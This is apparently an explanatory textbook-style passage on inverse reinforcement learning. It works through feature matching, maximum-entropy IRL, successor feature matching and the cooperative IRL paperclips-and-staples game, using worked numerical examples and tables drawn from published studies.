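Two of the styles had the same collision count, 0.06. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored everyone. For the first driver, the collision weight was the largest of the six that Abbeel and Ng report. For the second, it was about a hundredth of the middle-lane weight. The weights sensibly distinguish the two styles, which the collision count alone could not do. However, the theorems do not guarantee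 that the weights will turn out this well.

*Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) found the algorithm less dependable when a simulated robot arm had to reach for a target or place an object after a single demonstration. The algorithm swung between good and bad solutions, while the paper's own method settled on a good one. These swings are consistent with the theorems, which concern the best policy on the list or a mixture of the list, not the latest policy. In the tray example, the robot switches from all teas to all coffees, and only the mixture matches the demonstrated features.

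A performance guarantee also applies only to the situation in which the expert gave her demonstrations. On ordinary mornings, the patient person with weights (20, −1, −4) and the tidy person with weights (20, −1, −8) both nearly always use the careful method, which gives counts of (1, 4, 0). On the slow morning, the careful method gives (1, 7, 0) and the quick one (1, 2, 1), so the robot can't reproduce (1, 4, 0). It gets closest by using the careful method 42 per cent of the time, and would do this for both people, although the patient person would prefer the quick method every time and the tidy person the careful one. The robot needs an estimate of θ to give each of them what she wants.

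### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many mixtures of trays have expected counts of (1.32, 0.68). The robot could take tray a 66 per cent of the time and tray c the rest, or tray a 32 per cent of the time and tray b the rest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Abbeel and Ng had given no way to choose among them. Their rule selects the distribution over trajectories that matches the counts and has the most entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as the counts allow. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without a basis in the features.

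The form of this distribution follows from a short calculation. We maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ)φ(τ) equalling the observed average counts and to the probabilities adding up to 1. Giving each feature's constraint a multiplier, collected in a vector λ, and setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives log P(τ) = λ·φ(τ) + constant. If we write λ as βθ, then

P(τ | θ) = exp(βθ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

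where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues use β = 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by the same factor. For the trays, the result is the person's own mixture of 51, 31 and 19 per cent.

This turns feature matching into a way of estimating θ. For one demonstration, log P(τ | θ) = βθ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is β times the feature counts the model expects, so

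∇ log P(τ | θ) = β(φ(τ) − E_θ[φ])

With several demonstrations, the average observed counts replace φ(τ). The robot raises the weight of any feature the person collected more often than the model predicts, lowers the weight of any she collected less often, and stops when the observed and predicted counts agree. Abbeel and Ng's argument about value then applies to the robot's policy too. When actions have predictable results, the log-likelihood has no local peaks below its highest value, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

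The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so the robot can't list them all to compute E_θ[φ]. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. Each action's share of the total at a state is its probability there. A second pass forwards from the start gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these by the states' features and summing gives E_θ[φ].

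Suppose the robot sees only tray b, which has counts (1, 1). The model's expected counts are also (1, 1) whenever the two weights are equal, so the robot estimates that they are equal. The demonstration doesn't determine whether both weights are 0 or both are 1, because every tray holds two drinks, so only the difference between the weights affects the choice.

Tray a is harder to fit because no finite weights match its features. Starting from equal weights, the gradient is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), so the robot raises the weight on coffee and lowers the weight on tea. However far apart the weights move, b and c keep some probability, so the expected number of coffees stays below two. The gradient therefore never reaches zero, and the weights separate without limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL for the robot in their experiments, with a uniform prior that confined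 each weight to the range from −1 to 1. Within these limits, the estimate after tray a is (1, −1), and the robot expects her to choose a 87 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 51 per cent.

A few demonstrations give only rough counts, so another remedy is to allow for error in them. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's result that this amounts to penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the robot allows an error of 0.1 in each count, tray a separates the weights by only 2.4.

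More demonstrations also help. Suppose she carries tray a once and tray b twice. The average is (1.33, 0.67), and the estimated difference between the weights is 0.52, close to the true 0.5. Under this model, the robot uses only the average counts, so it would draw the same conclusion if she carried tray a twice and tray c once, which gives the same average. A person limited to one tray can't supply an average like this, which matters when she is choosing that tray to teach the robot.

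The conclusions also depend on β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it is hard to distinguish one θ from another when β is at either extreme. At β = 0, every θ predicts the counts (1, 1). At a very high β, any θ that favours coffee even slightly predicts counts close to (2, 0). Different strengths of preference predict visibly different behaviour only when β is between these extremes.

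### Choosing whole trajectories or single actions

The noisy-expert rule that Ramachandran and Amir used applies exp(βQ) to one action at a time, while maximum-entropy IRL applies the exponential to whole trajectories. The two agree when the task is a single choice, as with the trays, but they can differ when choices branch. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. A driver who follows the action rule takes each first turn half the time, so the route with its own first turn gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third of the trips.

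If drivers used the three routes equally often, a robot that assumed the action rule with β = 1 would conclude that the third route was worth about 0.7 less than the others. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect of the action rule, since routes with equal reward should be equally likely. But if drivers decide turn by turn, the maximum-entropy robot would infer the wrong rewards.

To compare the models on real behaviour, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

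| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action rule, cheapest route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the action rule is statistically significant but small. The action rule already achieves most of the gain over the fastest route, while maximum-margin planning, which also learns weights, achieves less than half of it.

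Road networks suit the method because a turn takes the driver where she expects. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(θ·φ(τ)) by the probability of the random outcomes along the trajectory. They describe this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. If the effect is larger, a robot using the formula can mistake the effects of chance for the driver's preferences. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 1, but the approximation weighs them by their average exponentiated rewards, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and (e⁰ + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2, and so predicts that she will choose the second action 61 per cent of the time. If she chose each action equally often, the robot would have to adjust its estimate of her weights to explain why she chose the second less often than predicted.

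### When the reward lies outside the features

Feature matching assumes that the features include everything the person cares about. Suppose she grinds her coffee by hand because a baby is asleep upstairs. This takes three minutes longer than the electric grinder, and the robot's features cover only cups, minutes and spills. The robot could match her counts by running the electric grinder and then standing still for three minutes, but the noise would wake the baby. Maximum-entropy IRL would also get her weights wrong. Because she keeps choosing the slower of two methods whose other features are identical, it would give minutes a positive weight, as if she enjoyed waiting.

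Abbeel and Ng show that if the features account for the true reward in every state to within an error of r, the robot's extra loss is at most proportional to r. With a discount factor of γ, the omitted part of the reward can add up to r/(1 − γ) to the expert's value and subtract as much from the robot's. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per step could therefore increase the robot's loss by up to 1 in total. This bound is reassuring only if somebody knows that r is small. Abbeel and Ng note that a robot could have a separate feature for every combination of state and action. The features could then represent any reward, but the robot couldn't apply what it learned about one state to another.

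Keeping a full probability distribution over θ doesn't solve the problem either, because the robot only compares the hypotheses it has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot should also estimate how well its best hypothesis explains the person's behaviour, and learn less from that behaviour when the fit is poor. In the kitchen, for example, the fit might be poor when she waits for no visible reason.

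In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) have the robot ask about the missing feature. The person guides the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, for example from right beside the cot to the far end of the garden. The robot learns the feature from these paths and adds it to its reward function. In tests on a physical robot arm and in a simulated user study, this method needed less data than learning a reward directly from the raw state, and the reward generalised better.

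A feature can also be on the robot's list but have no effect on the demonstrations, because the person wasn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models this with a separate rationality parameter for each feature. When a feature's parameter is near zero, every value of its weight explains the demonstrations equally well. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also starts from features that remain uncertain after teaching, and it can use a language model to generate the list from a description of the task. A longer list is less likely to omit something important, but it also gives the robot more weights to infer from the same demonstrations.

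### Successor feature matching

The robot can also learn its features from experience. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a way of matching features that takes less computation. Jain and colleagues presented the latest version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete planning problem in every round. Many later methods alternate in the same way between two steps, which form an adversarial game. A neural network learns a reward that separates the expert from the learner, and the learner then trains to get more of that reward. This training is slow, and often unstable without special techniques.

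Successor features make the game unnecessary. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted feature counts the learner expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The learner can estimate them one step at a time, since ψ at the current step should equal the current features plus γ times ψ at the next step. The value of the action under any weights w is then ψ(s, a)·w.

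Jain and colleagues directly compute the weights that best separate the expert from the learner, without a search. Among all weights of a given length, the gap is widest for those that point along μ_E − μ(π), the expert's counts minus the learner's. The learner computes this difference, adjusts its policy slightly to increase ψ·w, and repeats. The projection method uses almost the same weights but compares the expert with a mixture of earlier policies and then plans from scratch.

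These weights describe how the learner's feature counts differ from the person's, not what the person wants. If the learner always picks tray b, its counts are (1, 1) and the weights are proportional to (0.32, −0.32), which favour coffee. If it always picks tray a, the weights are proportional to (−0.68, 0.68), which favour tea even though the person places no value on tea. When the learner's counts match the person's, both weights are zero.

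Jain and colleagues train the features alongside the policy. In the version that worked best, the features are trained so that a network can predict the next state from them and the action. Because the features depend only on states, the learner doesn't need to know which actions the expert took, and could in principle learn from video or motion capture. The method still requires the expert's true reward to be a weighted sum of the learned features. They concede that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged information, but expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough.

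They tested it on ten simulated tasks in which a cheetah, a walker or a four-legged robot had to perform movements such as running, standing or jumping, with one demonstration per task from a trained agent. Its mean normalised return was 16 per cent higher than its competitors'. It had the best average return on six tasks but fell behind at least one adversarial method on the other four. On the cheetah's running task, for example, it scored 649 against 782.

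It was also much less sensitive to the quality of the underlying learning algorithm. With a weaker algorithm, its score on the four-legged running task rose from 672 to 706, while one adversarial method's score fell from 434 to 107. These returns show that the learned features were good enough for the tasks. They don't directly test whether the features spanned the true reward, and the reward for making a simulated body run fast is simpler than the reward of a person in a kitchen.

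A method that avoids the adversarial game isn't necessarily stable. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), IQ-Learn, an earlier non-adversarial method, failed to beat plain behaviour cloning in three of four environments, and a new adversarial method did far better than both. The comparison didn't include successor feature matching. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) identify a different problem with methods of this kind, which need complete expert trajectories from the environment where the learner will act. Their alternative needs only a few expert states from that environment, provided that it has complete trajectories from other environments that share its physics or its goal.

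For a robot that must help someone in new situations, the larger drawback of successor feature matching is that it produces a policy but no estimate of θ. On the slow morning, a robot using it would be no better able to help than Abbeel and Ng's robot. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can recover a reward function without the repeated planning. Its method first trains a network to imitate the expert's actions, then uses the network to calculate how the value of an action changes as the action changes, and works back from those values to the reward. Training was two to three times as fast as with the quickest rival methods in most settings, and the recovered rewards were at least as good. However, the robot has to see the expert's actions as well as her states, and the calculation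 is exact only if she is a noisy expert of the standard kind.

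## Why pursuing her own reward can lead a human away from expert behaviour

The methods described so far take the person's demonstrations as given. But someone who will go on using the robot has a stake in what it learns from her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this alone can stop her behaving like an expert. She needn't enjoy teaching or care about the robot. The argument has four premises:

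- Her reward depends partly on what the robot does later.
- What the robot does later depends on its belief about her reward weights.
- Its belief depends on what she does now.
- Some action costs her less now, compared with the expert's action, than it gains her later by changing the robot's belief.

If all four conditions hold, a person who maximises her total reward won't take the expert's action. The first three usually hold when somebody trains a robot for her own use. The fourth depends on the numbers and can fail even when the others hold.

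IRL leaves this incentive out by treating her as an expert. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell pointed out that on this assumption she couldn't tell the robot what she wants. Saying "I prefer tea" gives her no reward unless somebody acts on it, so a robot using IRL could learn from it only how she likes to talk.

### The robot plans for the average person

To work out what she gains from changing the robot's belief, we need to know how the robot will use it. In the deployment phase, it plans as if its average θ were the true one, and the proof is short. A policy π with expected feature counts μ(π) is worth θ·μ(π) to her, and the robot averages this over its belief, which no longer changes:

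E[θ·μ(π)] = E[θ]·μ(π)

The feature counts can be moved outside the expectation because they depend on the policy and the world, not on her preferences. The right-hand side is the value of π to someone whose weights are exactly E[θ]. The policy that is best for that imaginary person therefore has the highest expected reward for the real one. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for a robot that is uncertain about the reward in each state, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended it to the deployment phase of the game.

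The proof requires the reward to be linear in θ. If part of her reward grew with θ², the robot would have to average θ² itself. For a θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/3, while the square of the average θ is 1/4. The proof also requires that the robot get no more evidence about θ. A robot that could still watch her or ask questions might do better to start with an action that helps it learn, and planning for the average θ doesn't account for the value of learning.

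The theorem implies that a human's demonstration changes what the robot does in deployment only if it shifts the average of the robot's belief about the reward weights, however much it sharpens that belief.

### The paperclips-and-staples game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour can be a mistake with a small game about office supplies. The human makes something once while the robot watches, then the robot makes something once, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so her reward is

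R = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The human knows θ, while the robot assigns equal probability to every value between 0 and 1. She can make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number in each pair is the number of paperclips. The robot works much faster and can make (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0).

If the robot's average θ is m, its expected reward is 90(1 − m) for making only staples, 50 for making 50 of each, and 90m for making only paperclips. The robot therefore makes only staples when m is below 4/9, only paperclips when m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

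Now suppose she is an exact expert. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is a best choice only at θ = 0.5, where all three options are worth the same. A literal robot draws its conclusions accordingly:

| She makes | Robot concludes | Robot's average θ | Robot makes | Her total reward |
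|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | θ is below 0.5 | 0.25 | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | θ is exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | (50, 50) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | θ is above 0.5 | 0.75 | (90, 0) | 92θ |

The middle columns depend on the policy the robot assumes. If it assumed she made one of each whenever θ was in the middle third of the range, it would infer from two staples that θ was below 1/3, and its average estimate of θ would be 1/6 instead of 1/4.

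Once she takes the robot into account, she is choosing among 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. She does best with 51 of each when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, so θ must be between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert would make one of each at only a single point in that range.

A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly better. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1 from her own work and 50 from the robot's, for a total of 51, so she gives up 0.02 from her own work to gain 4.1 from the robot's.

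In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, E is the expert's policy, br(E) is the robot's best response to it, and br(br(E)) is the human's best response to that robot. Their theorem is that there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(E)) ≠ E

IRL is the robot's best response to an expert. But if the robot uses IRL, the human has a reason to stop behaving like an expert.

She still teaches the robot only as far as doing so increases her total reward. At θ = 0.445, she would like the robot to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, compared with 49.95 for 90 staples. To get this, she would have to make one of each herself instead of two staples, which would lower her reward by 0.11, more than the 0.05 she would gain. She therefore makes two staples, and the robot makes the slightly worse choice of 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that experienced users will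 give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning", which is a little too strong, because this person understands the robot perfectly well and still chooses to leave it misinformed.

The literal robot infers the wrong θ for some of the people who do teach it. When a person with θ = 0.46 makes one of each, it infers that her θ is exactly 0.5. A robot using her actual rule would infer only that θ was between 0.446 and 0.554. The average of that range is also 0.5, so both robots make 50 of each, and the error doesn't reduce her reward. Her policy and the literal robot's are best responses to each other, even though the robot's model of her behaviour is wrong.

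### How much she gains

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report the average gain from the change of policy, but it is easy to calculate. An expert with a literal robot gets 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. The larger of the two averages 0.75, so her average reward is 69. A person who follows the best response averages about 69.27. Only about 11 per cent of people have a θ in the range where the two policies differ, and those people gain 2.5 on average.

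The gain is so small partly because expert demonstrations already bring the average close to the 69.28 or so it would have reached if the robot had known θ from the start. The robot can infer which item the expert prefers from her single choice, and it needs to know little else. The instructive policy recovers almost all of the remaining loss. Expert demonstrations left a much larger loss in the simulated navigation task that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied, where the robot had more to learn.

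The size of the gain also depends on the numbers chosen for the game. The next table varies how many items the robot can make if it makes only one kind, and keeps everything else the same.

| Robot's output of a single item | θ for which she departs from the expert | Average total, expert | Average total, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 51.50 | 51.50 |
| 70 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 54.00 | 57.13 |
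| 80 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 61.50 | 62.72 |
| 90 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 69.00 | 69.27 |
| 100 | None | 76.50 | 76.50 |

At 70 items, over 40 per cent of people have a reason to depart from expert behaviour, and average reward rises by almost 6 per cent. At 60 and 100 items, nobody has a reason to.

### When the incentive disappears

If the robot can make 100 of one item, the human has no reason to deviate from expert behaviour, because the same kind of option is always best for both of them. Fifty of each is then halfway between 100 staples and 100 paperclips, just as one of each is halfway between two staples and two paperclips. With a linear reward, the halfway option is never better than the better of the two extremes. Someone with θ = 0.49 wants the robot to make only staples, and she can get that by making two staples herself.

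In the original game, the robot can make 100 items in total if it splits its work but only 90 if it specialises, while the human makes two either way. People with θ near 0.5 therefore want the robot to split its work, even though they have no reason to split their own. An expert demonstration shows the best action for the human's own abilities, so it can mislead a robot whose abilities are different. In this game, the human has an incentive to teach only because the robot's abilities differ from hers.

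The human has no incentive to depart from expert behaviour if the robot can make only 60 items when it makes a single type. After seeing two staples, a literal robot has an average θ of 0.25 and expects a reward of 45 from making only staples. Making 50 of each gives a reward of 50, so it does that instead, and it makes the same choice after every other demonstration. What she does still affects the robot's belief about θ but not its behaviour, so she may as well collect the most reward from her own two items.

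The same thing can happen if the robot assumes that she makes many mistakes. Suppose again that it can make 90 of one item, but now it treats her as a noisy expert. With a rationality parameter of β = 1, the robot's average θ is about 0.35 after she makes two staples. This is low enough for it to make only staples, so her best policy is the same as before. With β = 0.25, the average is about 0.46, and the robot makes 50 of each whatever she does.

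She might also get little or nothing from the robot's later work, for example because she is about to change jobs. But in the original game, she only has to value that work slightly for teaching to be worthwhile. At θ = 0.49, she should make one of each unless an item the robot makes is worth less to her than about 1/200 of the same item made now.

In their 2016 abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that "optimality in isolation is suboptimal", which sounds like a claim about every cooperative game. They prove only that some games have this property, for which one example is enough. The proof doesn't show how common such games are or how much reward is at stake in them. A designer can't assume that users will always teach, or that they will give expert demonstrations merely because the task looks simple. They draw the lesson that wrong assumptions about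 users are a notorious source of bugs, and cite an investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, in which a radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses.

### What she has to know about the robot

Calculating her best response assumes that she can predict what the robot will learn. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, argues, however, that in more complicated robotic tasks, people may find it easier to give nearly optimal demonstrations than to teach optimally. To teach optimally, a person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

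In the office game, she needs to know only what the robot can make and to expect that one of each will lead it to make 50 of each. She doesn't need to know its learning algorithm. After seeing one of each, a robot that assumes a noisy expert also reaches a mean of 0.5 for θ, by symmetry, and a robot that ignores the demonstration has the same mean from its prior. If she is wrong that the robot is learning at all, she loses 0.02 in reward at θ = 0.49.

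A larger task is much harder for her, because she would have to work out how an entire trajectory changes the robot's estimates of many weights, and then how those estimates change its plans. Hadfield-Menell accepted in the interview with Filan that cognitive limits restrict how much people can communicate about their goals. A designer can't choose the human's policy, which depends on her biology, training and upbringing. The robot's problem is also hard, partly because, according to *AssistanceZero*, larger assistance games require accurate models of human users.

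The theorem is about what would earn her the most reward, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it does make the theorem a weaker basis for predicting what real people do. The game's reward function leaves out the effort of working out the best demonstration. If that takes more effort than it saves, her best choice overall may be to act as an expert. People often change their behaviour when they know a learner is watching, but they may not choose the demonstration that is best in theory.

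### Agreeing on what an action means

When the robot's way of interpreting her is fixed, the human only has to work out her own best response. Finding the best pair of policies is harder because both can change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before she learned her θ. They concede that computing this pair doesn't solve the game in practice, where neither player can be sure of the other's strategy. Their method assumes that somebody can program both players to follow the same plan, which they say "may not be feasible in reality", although such a plan might help to train people as teachers. They leave it to future research to explain how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

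When the robot can make 60 of one item, an expert human and a literal robot get 51.5 on average, and neither can do better by changing alone. They can do better together if she makes two of the same item only when her preference is strong, with θ below 0.18 or above 0.82, and one of each otherwise. If the robot knows this, it can infer from two paperclips that her θ averages about 0.91, so it makes 60 paperclips and expects a reward of 54.7 from them, instead of 50 from making 50 of each item. The average total rises to about 52.95. Both have to change, because if only she does, she gives up reward on her own items and the robot still makes 50 of each.

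Hadfield-Menell proves in the 2021 thesis that two policies can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair. In the example, a robot will have to choose between a world with lava and one without. Some people like lava and others dislike it equally strongly, but lava doesn't affect the human's reward during her demonstration, and she has several equally good paths to choose from. If she picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about her preference. But if one path signals that she likes lava and another that she doesn't, the robot learns her preference without reducing her reward from the demonstration.

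But the opposite code would work just as well. If she uses one code and the robot uses the other, it will choose wrongly every time, even though she has given it all the information it needs.

Even the original office game has a stable reversed code. Suppose the human and the robot both understand two paperclips to mean "make staples" and two staples to mean "make paperclips". If her θ is 0.1, she makes two paperclips, worth 0.2, and gets 90 staples, worth 81. If making one of each still leads to 50 of each, the average total is about 68.28, only 1 less than with the ordinary code. But if the robot follows the reversed code while she follows the ordinary one, she makes two staples and gets 90 paperclips, for a total of 10.8 instead of 82.8.

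A literal robot can't make that mistake, because it always interprets two staples as a sign that she likes staples. She can predict this without any prior agreement with the robot. The robot's assumption that she is an expert may be false, but it gives her actions a meaning she can use to teach it.

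## Computing an instructive demonstration by matching features

In the office game, the human can find her best demonstration by trying all three. Someone steering a robot across a map has far too many routes to try them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that scores a route on the reward it earns her and on how closely its feature counts resemble those the robot would expect from a person with her reward weights.

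### The cost of exact planning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies in a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for a single coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a list of actions, one for each possible θ. The coordinator can ignore the game's history because the current state and the robot's belief about θ contain everything relevant to the decision.

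This is much easier than planning for partners who each have their own stream of private observations, but even with five actions and ten possible sets of weights, the planner has 5¹⁰ lists, or almost ten million, to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that exact solutions had been intractable, and gives a method that reduces the running time exponentially. Hadfield-Menell explains in the thesis that this is possible because the human knows θ. She can work out her best reply to any plan of the robot's, so the planner can discard every list that doesn't contain those replies.

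The 2016 rule is meant for the smaller problem of finding the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL. Even this problem takes a lot of computation to solve exactly. With five possible actions at each step, there are 390,625 possible eight-step demonstrations. For each one, an exact method would have to run the robot's inference, find the policy the robot would then follow, and score that policy by the human's true reward.

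### The rule

The human chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration, which is all an exact expert would consider. The second term subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the feature counts she shows and φ_θ, the average counts the robot expects from a person with weights θ. A maximum-entropy robot computes this average over every possible trajectory, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.

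The number η sets how much reward she will give up to reduce that squared distance by one. At η = 0, she behaves as an exact expert. If η is very large, she shows whichever trajectory comes closest to φ_θ, regardless of its reward.

φ_θ is a sensible target because maximum-entropy IRL looks for weights whose predicted feature counts equal the observed ones. If the demonstrator could show the robot exactly φ_θ, her true weights would be among those that satisfy this condition. But she usually can't, because φ_θ is an average over many trajectories and she gives only one.

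The second term is useful only if the robot must apply her weights to a new situation. If it only had to repeat the demonstrated task with the same options, she would do best to show it the highest-reward trajectory to copy.

The penalty also makes the search for a trajectory slightly harder. An expert can add up rewards one step at a time, but the squared distance depends on the feature totals for the whole trajectory. An instructive demonstrator's best next action therefore depends on both where she is and the features she has already collected.

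### Choosing a tray to teach with

The three trays from the section on feature matching illustrate the rule. Tray a holds two coffees, tray b holds a coffee and a tea, and tray c holds two teas. The person's reward weights are 0.5 for coffee and 0 for tea. A maximum-entropy robot with β = 1 expects a person with these weights to choose trays averaging about 1.32 coffees and 0.68 teas.

| Tray | Her reward | Squared distance from (1.32, 0.68) | Score at η = 0.5 | Score at η = 1 |
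|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (2, 0) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| b (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| c (0, 2) | 0 | 3.49 | −1.74 | −3.49 |

An exact expert carries tray a. Tray b gives her 0.5 less reward but reduces the squared distance by about 0.72, so the rule selects it once η exceeds 0.5/0.72, or about 0.70. Tray c is never the best choice.

If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the robot's best-fitting estimate after tray a is again (1, −1). After tray b, any two equal weights fit equally well, so we can take the middle of the range, (0, 0), as its estimate. This is a distance of 0.5 from her true weights, while (1, −1) is 1.12 away. By this measure, tray b is the better lesson, although the robot can't tell from it that she prefers coffee.

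This comparison depends on the robot using the single best-fitting set of weights. A robot that starts with a uniform prior and averages over its belief would arrive at about (0.25, −0.25) after tray a, which is 0.35 from the truth. Its average after tray b would still be (0, 0), so tray a would be the better lesson by the same measure. The theorem about the deployment phase concerns the average, but the reward maps that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print show the robot's most probable weights. The rule is the same for both kinds of robot and selects tray b if η is above 0.70.

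### Why closer weights can lead to worse choices

Both of these distances are proxies for what the human ultimately cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that regret is the correct measure of similarity between feature counts, and that they use squared distance because computing regret takes a lot of computation.

To see how the two can differ, suppose the robot uses the best-fitting weights and later has to choose between two options by itself. If it values both equally, it picks either one with equal probability.

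| Later options | Their true values | Robot taught with tray a | Robot taught with tray b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 or 0 | Takes (1, 0), regret 0 | Tosses a coin, average regret 0.25 |
| (1, 3) or (0, 0) | 0.5 or 0 | Takes (0, 0), regret 0.5 | Tosses a coin, average regret 0.25 |

In the first case, the robot has to bring one coffee or one tea. The robot taught with tray a makes the right choice even though its weights are further from the true ones, because it has learned which drink she prefers. In the second case, the robot can bring a coffee and three teas or nothing. The robot taught with tray a wrongly brings nothing because it has inferred that she dislikes tea, when she doesn't mind it. The robot taught with tray b gets this right half the time.

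The person also has to recover the 0.5 in reward that she lost by choosing tray b. Her choice gains her an average of 0.25 each time the robot faces the second choice, so she comes out ahead only if the robot will face it more than twice. If the robot will face only the first choice, demonstrating tray b lowers her reward both during the demonstration and afterwards. The rule selects the same tray in both cases because it doesn't include what the robot will do later, so a designer has to account for that when setting η.

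The same difficulty arises whenever we measure how far apart two reward functions are. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary distance can be large between rewards that differ only in scale, and tiny between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, the weights (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart, but a person with the first weights wants coffee and a person with the second wants to avoid it.

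Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example in which the later situation matters. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot learns that she prefers A to C and C to B. The robot correctly goes to A as long as A is available, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, her least favourite. They also point out that a wrong reward function does no harm in an environment where the robot's actions don't affect what happens next, so no measure of distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment.

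A better measure can still help in a known environment. The distances that Skalse and colleagues propose first remove differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as its overall scale. In a given environment, such a distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. Even rescaling alone would change how the trays compare. If we scale each set of weights to length 1 and leave (0, 0) as it is, the estimate from tray a is 0.77 from the truth and the estimate from tray b is 1 away. But to use such a distance in the rule, the human would have to work out what the robot would infer from every candidate demonstration, which is part of the computation the rule was designed to avoid.

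Squared distance between feature counts also depends on the units. If a robot recorded waiting time in seconds instead of minutes, the squared gap for that feature would be 3,600 times larger, even though the person minded waiting no more than before. The same η would then make her give up much more reward to match the expected waiting time. This matters less in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, where all the features were of the same type.

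### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated grid navigation task. The human and the robot each controlled the same vehicle for half the time. The human went first, starting from the middle of the map, and could move the vehicle north, south, east or west, or leave it in place. The robot watched and inferred her reward weights using maximum-entropy IRL. It then took control from a random location and maximised the reward it had inferred.

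Each feature was a radial basis function, which is highest at its centre and falls smoothly with distance. The robot had the locations of the centres but had to infer how much the human valued being near them.

On the example map where the expert never visits the second area of high reward, the instructive demonstration goes through both areas, and the robot infers a reward map from it that is much closer to the true one. The second area matters in deployment because the robot may start nearer to it than to the first.

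The main experiment compared an exact expert with a human who followed the rule, using maps with 3 features and maps with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested 500 randomly drawn sets of weights in each of these four conditions, using the same sets for both kinds of human. They chose η beforehand by cross-validation, trying several values on sample cases and keeping the best.

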